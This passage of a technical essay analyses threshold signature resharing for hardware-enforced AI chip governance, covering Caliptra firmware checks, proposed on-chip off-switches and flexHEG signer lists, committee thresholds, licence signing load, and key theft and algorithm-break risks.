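Some newer schemes use isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves. The key k determines how far to move from a public starting curve, and the public key is the curve at the end. Moving by a and then by b has the same effect as moving by a + b. Holders can therefore move one after another, each by its share times its Lagrange weight. With the shares 6 and 7, holder 1 moves by 12 and holder 2 by −7, for a total of 5.

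PIVOT, which Sharma and Srivastava presented in August 2026, uses such a key, and its servers can reshare it to a new committee with a different threshold. PIVOT does not produce signatures, but it shows that resharing also works for keys other than the usual number-based ones.

The proofs are more complicated because nobody can combine two public curves the way Feldman's check multiplies two commitments. The servers publish separate commitments to their shares, and each must prove that the number it committed to is the one it used to move the curve. Separate proofs that it knows each number are not enough, because the two numbers might differ.

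The table compares the schemes:

| Scheme | What the holders share | Does adding shares of zero work? | What else they must renew | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS | One number modulo a public prime | Yes | Nothing specific to BLS | In use on the Internet Computer |
| Schnorr | One number modulo a public prime | Yes | Unused nonces | Established methods apply; the proof by Cimatti and colleagues has a gap |
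| ECDSA | One number modulo a public prime | Yes | Paillier keys or similar secrets, unused nonces | Security proof against a mobile adversary |
| RSA | A whole number, because the natural modulus must stay secret | Only with whole-number methods that limit the size of shares | Set-up for zero-knowledge proofs, in the 1999 protocol | Several protocols with security arguments, and an attack on URSA |
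| ML-DSA | Two lists of small numbers | Yes, if the shares may be large | Mask seeds, prepared shares of y | A sketch without an analysis of mobile adversaries |
| Hash-based | A seed, or a large table of secret values | For storage, but holders cannot sign efficiently with shares of a seed | The record of used one-time keys must pass to the new committee | No efficient general method |
| Isogeny-based | One number that determines a movement between curves | Yes | Commitments and certificates for each epoch | Security analysis by Sharma and Srivastava, for a service that does not sign |

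## AI chips with a fixed verification key

A chip that checks signatures needs a public key that an attacker cannot swap for another. Manufacturers therefore fix the key, or a hash of it, in the chip's one-time fuses or circuit wiring, where nobody can replace it later. Whoever can sign with the matching private key controls what software the chip runs and, in some proposals, whether it runs at all. Governments or institutions that want to share this control for the life of the chip need a way to change the signers without changing the public key.

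### How a chip checks a signature

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* is an open-source design for the part of a chip that checks firmware, the chip's lowest-level software, at start-up. The chip's vendor can have up to four ECDSA keys, plus either up to four ML-DSA keys or up to 32 keys for LMS, a hash-based scheme. The fuses store only a 384-bit hash of the two key lists. Each firmware package brings the lists themselves, the two keys in use and the signatures. The chip then goes through four checks:

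1. It hashes the lists and compares the result with the fuses.
2. It hashes each key in use and compares the result with that key's entry in the lists.
3. It reads the revocation fuses, which have one bit per key, and rejects a key whose bit someone has burnt.
4. It verifies one signature with each of the two keys.

If any check fails, the chip rejects the firmware. The package also needs two signatures from the chip's owner, such as a cloud company, made with the owner's own keys.

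Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes using signatures to control whether an AI chip works. Thousands of small security blocks would each control an essential piece of circuitry, such as a switch that routes data. Each block starts with a usage allowance of 0. The block generates a random number, and an authoriser signs a licence for that number. The block checks the licence against a public key wired into the circuit and, if the signature is valid, adds to its allowance. Every operation uses up part of the allowance, and at 0 the block stops the circuitry it controls. Nobody can reuse a licence, because the next request contains a different random number.

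A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Petrie prefers wiring to fuses because nobody can misprogram the wiring after manufacture. But the manufacturer needs the public key before it can make the masks that print the circuit, so the first committee must create its key before the first chip exists. The key may then have to last through several changes of membership.

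Fused keys and signed firmware are already in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a RAND report that describes both in the H100. Caliptra is a published design with public start-up code. The off-switch and flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) are only proposals, and Ansari finds no working prototype of either. FlexHEG would add a separate processor to each AI chip to check how people use the chip.

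### Three ways to change the signers

Resharing leaves the chip as it is. The chip keeps checking one signature against one joint public key.

FlexHEG uses a list of signers that updates can change. In the design that Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, each signer has a separate key, and an update needs signatures from k of the n signers on the list. The processor hashes the update and goes through the signatures. It skips any from signers who are not on the list and any second signature from the same signer, verifies the rest, and accepts the update once it has counted k valid ones. An update can add or remove signers or change k. (The published pseudocode counts names rather than keys, so a list with one key under two names would give its holder two votes.)

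The third method uses spare fused keys. In Caliptra, someone burns the revocation bit of the old key in every chip, and the vendor signs the next firmware with another key from the list. The chip has to restart fully, because Caliptra rejects an update to a running chip if the update's vendor key differs from the one used at the last full start.

| | Resharing a joint key | Updatable list of signers | Spare fused keys |
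|---|---|---|---|
| Chip cost | One key and one signature check | A processor, protected rewritable memory and k signature checks | A 384-bit hash and 8 or 36 revocation bits |
| Who can make the change | Any t holders, without access to the chips | Any k signers on the list, by updating every chip | Whoever can burn fuses in every chip, together with the holders of a spare key |
| Can the chip tell committees apart? | No | Yes, once it has the update | Only if they use different keys |
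| Evidence of who signed | None in the signature | k individual signatures | Which key signed, but not which holders |
| Recovery after theft | Refresh, if the thief has fewer than t shares | Replace the stolen keys, unless the thief has k of them and acts first | Revoke the stolen key and use a spare |

A great advantage of the list over resharing is that old signers lose their power over a chip once it installs an update that removes them and blocks any return to earlier versions, even if they kept their private keys. But a chip that has spent two years in a warehouse without updates still accepts the signers on its old list. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring every chip to get a periodic licence that states the oldest version it may run. A chip with an outdated list would still accept licences from the old signers, so those signers should destroy their keys anyway.

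Putting a committee number in each signed message would not give resharing the same advantage. A chip could reject licences from committee 3 after seeing one from committee 4, just as Caliptra rejects firmware whose security version is too low, but a quorum of the old committee could still sign a licence with any number in it. To shut out the old committee, the chip needs a signature that the old committee cannot make, which requires a new public key and somewhere to store it.

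A single guarantee processor can easily store a rewritable list, but storage is harder for Petrie's blocks. Each block treats everything outside itself as untrusted, so thousands of blocks per chip would each need their own list. Signature size also matters, because an ML-DSA signature takes 4,627 bytes in Caliptra's format, compared with 96 for an ECDSA signature. Five ML-DSA signatures would add a negligible 23 kilobytes to a firmware update, but sending them to each of 1,000 blocks would take 23 megabytes per chip for every round of licences.

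Resharing provides the least evidence of who approved an update. *FedPoP* (2025) explains that a verifier can check a threshold signature without identifying the signers. The holders could record every signing request in a signed log, but holders who sign in secret would leave those requests out. With a list, the signatures prove who approved an update. Proving that a state did not sign something is harder, and Petrie and Aarne think it would take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains that state's private key.

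The list can be worse than a joint key after a large theft. A thief with k private keys can sign an update that removes all the legitimate signers, who then lose control of every chip that installs it. If the thief instead has t shares of a joint key, they can sign forever but cannot stop the committee from signing too.

Spare keys allow recovery from such a theft if the thief did not also get the spares. But a chip accepts the stolen key until someone burns the key's revocation bit, and a chip owner who benefits from the theft has no reason to do so. Resharing is also still needed, because the manufacturer fixes the spare keys before anyone knows who will sit on the committee in ten years. The first holders of a spare therefore have to pass it on, and they could keep their old shares.

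The three methods can work together. Each state on a flexHEG list could split its key among several agencies and reshare it when an agency closes, while changes among the states are made through the list. In Caliptra, a different committee could hold each spare key. Each committee would have to share two private keys, one for ECDSA and one for the second scheme. If the second scheme is LMS, each key can sign only 32,768 times because Caliptra's LMS trees have 15 levels, and the committee must also give the next committee a record of which one-time keys it has used.

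### What a committee of states could do

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) models a system in which affected people vote on how much computing an AI agent may use, and a signed licence enforces the result. It concludes that whoever holds the licence-signing key is the governing authority. If the key is shared, any t holders acting together have that authority, whatever the terms of their treaty.

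Suppose nine states share a signing key, and any five of them can sign with it. Any five can also pass the key to a group of their choice. They could include a tenth state, exclude the other four, or give the whole key to a single ministry. The chips would accept the new group's signatures, and the excluded states would have four shares, one too few to sign.

Any five states can also block every signature and every resharing by refusing to take part, because only four would be left. In general, blocking takes n − t + 1 holders. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the number as n − k for a list that needs k votes out of n. This is one too few, because if four of nine states refuse, the other five can still approve an update.

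| Committee | States needed to sign or pass on the key | States needed to block | States common to any two signing groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 | At least 1 |
| 6-of-9 | 6 | 4 | At least 3 |
| 7-of-9 | 7 | 3 | At least 5 |
| 9-of-9 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

Petrie's blocks act as an off-switch because they stop when their allowance runs out, so five states can shut down every chip by refusing to sign. If those states all belong to one alliance, a single political decision is enough. A higher threshold makes the key harder to misuse, but it also means that fewer states need to refuse to shut down every chip.

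Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. In their basic design, all approvers must sign a new set of rules, which the chips run for a limited time, such as three months. If negotiations fail, a smaller group, such as a majority, can extend the current rules, so that one state cannot force concessions from the others by refusing to sign. Two joint keys in each chip could implement this design, with a 9-of-9 key for new rules and a 5-of-9 key for extensions. But a state that deleted its share of the 9-of-9 key would permanently prevent new rules, since the others could neither sign with the key nor reshare it.

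A state could instead get a veto by holding several shares. In a 7-of-9 sharing, a state with three shares can block every signature but cannot sign alone. In a 5-of-9 sharing, a state needs five shares for a veto, and those five would also give it sole control of the key.

Even if every state behaves well, a departure changes how many states it takes to sign or to block. When one of the nine states leaves, the other eight can reshare the key among themselves. If they keep the threshold at 5, blocking takes only four states instead of five. If they lower it to 4, blocking still takes five, but four states can now sign or pass on the key. The threshold and the number of states needed to block always add up to n + 1, where n is the size of the committee, so a committee of eight cannot keep both at 5.

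The departing state's old share is useless by itself. But if five of the founding states leave over the years and each kept a share from the same epoch, they can license chips indefinitely. The current committee might never find out. In Petrie's design, requests and licences probably travel through the chip's owner, so the former members could supply a secret data centre with licences without contacting anyone else. An inspector also couldn't search all of a state's archives for a copied share.

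Current members may also sign two conflicting decisions. Aarne and Petrie describe approvers who agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for their own data centres. In a 7-of-9 committee, any two signing groups share at least five states, so at least five would have to sign both decisions. In a 5-of-9 committee, one state signing both could be enough, if four others sign each version in good faith. After a handover to entirely new members, an old quorum and the new committee may have no member in common, so they could sign conflicting decisions without any state signing both.

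Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's private key in a tamper-resistant processor that numbers everything it signs, so that a state could not issue two versions with conflicting numbers. They leave the details to further research. If such processors held shares of a joint key, they would also have to block resharing to any machine that does not enforce the numbering rule.

### Signing 23,000 licences a second

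Firmware puts little strain on a committee, because one signature works for every chip of the same model. Petrie's licences are different, because each one answers a random number from a single block. Petrie's example has 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences per block per day. That makes 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second if each needs its own signature. (Over five years this comes to 3.65 trillion, a tenth of the total that Petrie gives.)

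The real load could be much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Licensing all of them would take about 468,000 signatures a second, or 4.7 million if each chip has the 10,000 blocks that Petrie uses to estimate the circuit area.

In a 5-of-9 committee, each signature needs contributions from five holders. At 23,000 signatures a second, each of the nine would make about 12,900 contributions a second if they divided the work evenly. A holder that signs at this rate must keep its share on machines that are always online, which is riskier than taking it out of a safe once a month to sign firmware. The ECDSA signatures in Petrie's main design add to the work, because the holders must also multiply secret numbers for each signature.

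The committee could reduce the load by signing one licence for a whole chip. The chip would arrange its 1,000 random numbers in a hash tree, and the committee would sign the root. Each block would receive the signature and ten hashes, enough to check that its number is in the tree. A million chips would then need 23 signatures a second, and 20.2 million would need 468. But each block would have to compute ten more hashes per licence, and Ansari already considers 40,000 transistors tight once designers add protection against physical attacks.

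A single tree could also cover all the requests that arrive in a minute, which would take only 1,440 signatures a day. But the holders would have to check which chips were in each tree before signing it. If they signed without checking, whoever compiled the requests would decide which chips could run.

A committee could also delegate the work to a fast server by signing a certificate for the server's key. The certificate should expire soon, in case someone steals that key, but Petrie's blocks count operations rather than time, so they could not detect when it had expired. Another option is a hardware security module that holds the complete key and signs whenever t members approve. Porechna (2026), in *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization*, points out that anyone who breaks into such a module can sign alone, so the committee would lose the protection of sharing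 the key.

The committee also has to refresh its shares while requests keep arriving. If it stopped signing for an hour at 23,000 requests a second, 83 million requests would pile up. With 20% spare capacity, it would need five hours to catch up. Running chips would keep working through the pause if their licences lasted long enough. Petrie suggests licences valid for days, to allow time to restore a broken connection. If licences lasted two days and blocks renewed them every 12 hours, every running chip would have at least 36 hours left. But the allowance returns to 0 whenever a chip loses power, so a chip that restarted during the pause would have to wait until signing resumed.

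The holders can avoid a pause by preparing the new shares in the background and tying every signing session to one epoch, as PIVOT does. If a session takes one second, about 23,000 are open at the switch, and these either finish with the old shares or start again. The holders can then erase the old shares within seconds of the last confirmation that the new ones are safe. They also have to discard any random numbers they prepared under the old shares. A ten-minute supply would cover 14 million signatures, so they should let it run down before each refresh.

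### Exposed keys

Resharing cannot protect a key that has already leaked. A thief who once had t shares from the same epoch can compute the polynomial's value at 0, which is the key, and every later polynomial has the same value there. The committee can only revoke the key, if the chips allow that, or replace the chips. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that an old generation of AI chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one comes out. A thief could therefore use a stolen signing key for several years, even if the manufacturer immediately put a new verification key in its next model.

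Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage. The committee would then have to refresh and reshare several keys, but with one handover every few years, even a hundred would be manageable.

A key can also be exposed from the start. With ordinary signed firmware, the manufacturer creates the private key and signs alone. If it later split that key among nine states, it could still have a complete copy, and resharing would not remove that copy. For a wired key, the committee should therefore use distributed key generation before the manufacturer makes the chip's masks.

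Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places so that an attacker cannot disable all chips by destroying the keys. However, a backup of the complete key would let anyone who decrypts it bypass the committee. Share repair makes such a backup unnecessary as long as at least t holders still have their shares.

### Broken algorithms

Splitting a private key into shares protects it only as long as nobody can compute it from the public key. If someone finds a way to do that, a chip with only one hardwired signature algorithm can't reject the signatures they forge.

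Petrie lists a broken algorithm among the possible attacks on the off-switch, and warns that a state may know of weaknesses it keeps secret. Ansari cites a similar concern from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that processors with built-in cryptography need replacing once an algorithm is no longer fit for use.

Caliptra checks two signatures, so an attacker who could forge ECDSA signatures would still need a valid ML-DSA or LMS signature to get firmware past the vendor check. Caliptra's lists also contain hashes of the spare keys, so a spare public key can stay secret until its first use. This secrecy could protect the spares if an attack took months to extract each private key, but only until the vendor published firmware signed with a spare.

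Petrie proposes giving different blocks different signature algorithms, including some designed to resist quantum computers. A chip works only if most of its essential circuitry does, so an attacker who broke one algorithm would unlock too few blocks to use the chip, provided no single algorithm controlled most of the blocks. The committee would need shares of a key for each algorithm and would have to sign with every key.

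Some blocks could use AES, a symmetric cipher, instead of signatures. Petrie recommends that each block store a different secret, so that an attacker who extracts one secret cannot unlock the other blocks. With 100 such blocks per chip, a million chips would have 100 million secret keys. Moving them would take about 14 hours at the fastest per-key rate reported earlier, 1,994 keys a second between committees of ten, which is slow but possible for a handover every few years. However, the holders would have to compute AES jointly for every licence, because they cannot combine separate results as they can with a Schnorr signature.

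Separate keys make it easier to change algorithms. Porechna compares systems that produce one ordinary signature with systems in which the verifier counts several. Changing the algorithm for a joint signature usually requires new shares and a new signing protocol for everyone, whereas signers whose signatures are counted separately can switch at different times. No design Porechna surveyed did all three of these things: produce an ordinary signature, prevent anyone from signing alone, and let the committee keep its shares and protocol when the algorithm changed. Porechna does not claim that such a design is impossible.

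For flexHEG, nine states could therefore move from ECDSA to ML-DSA one at a time, as long as the processor supported both. The processor would have to support ML-DSA before anyone broke ECDSA, because an attacker who could forge k signatures could install their own update first. Petrie and Aarne recommend using quantum-resistant signatures from the start.

### Proposals without prototypes

The chips that would need such a committee are still years away. Ansari rates off-switches and flexHEG as requiring research and development, and calls shared cryptographic control of AI training runs speculative because no prototype exists. Ansari cites estimates that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take about four more years until enough chips have them. If a committee created its joint key at the start of development, five and a half to eight years could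 pass before its chips were widespread.

Chandra and colleagues write that hardware mechanisms "now prototype" this kind of enforcement, which seems to contradict Ansari. But their paper presents a mathematical model and reports no hardware tests of its own. Petrie and Aarne do mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use. This is a useful component, but it does not show that a chip can enforce licences from a committee or that the committee can safely change its members.

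The 2026 papers give little detail on how to keep the keys. Chandra and colleagues call custody a basic trust assumption and suggest splitting the key among stakeholder representatives, or giving it to a regulator or an escrow agent, without choosing among them. Ansari lists key management as an open question, along with how to select the signatories and what to do when one doesn't respond. Resharing lets a committee replace a member who doesn't respond, but it doesn't determine who may join or how long the others should wait.

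Proposals for international agreements already depend on such keys. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight of them, and six include kill-switches (four proposals), firmware-based licensing (three) or both. Their list of enforcement measures has no entry for who keeps the signing keys or how custody is transferred.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to hardware governance is adoption rather than technology, because companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Intel and AMD would have to take part before any law required it. For shared signing keys, adoption and technology are hard to separate. A manufacturer would have to wire a public key into its chips without controlling the private key, and trust a committee to keep signing for as long as its customers use the chips. It has little reason to do so until someone has shown that such a committee can issue licences at full load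 and pass its key to a new committee without stopping the chips.
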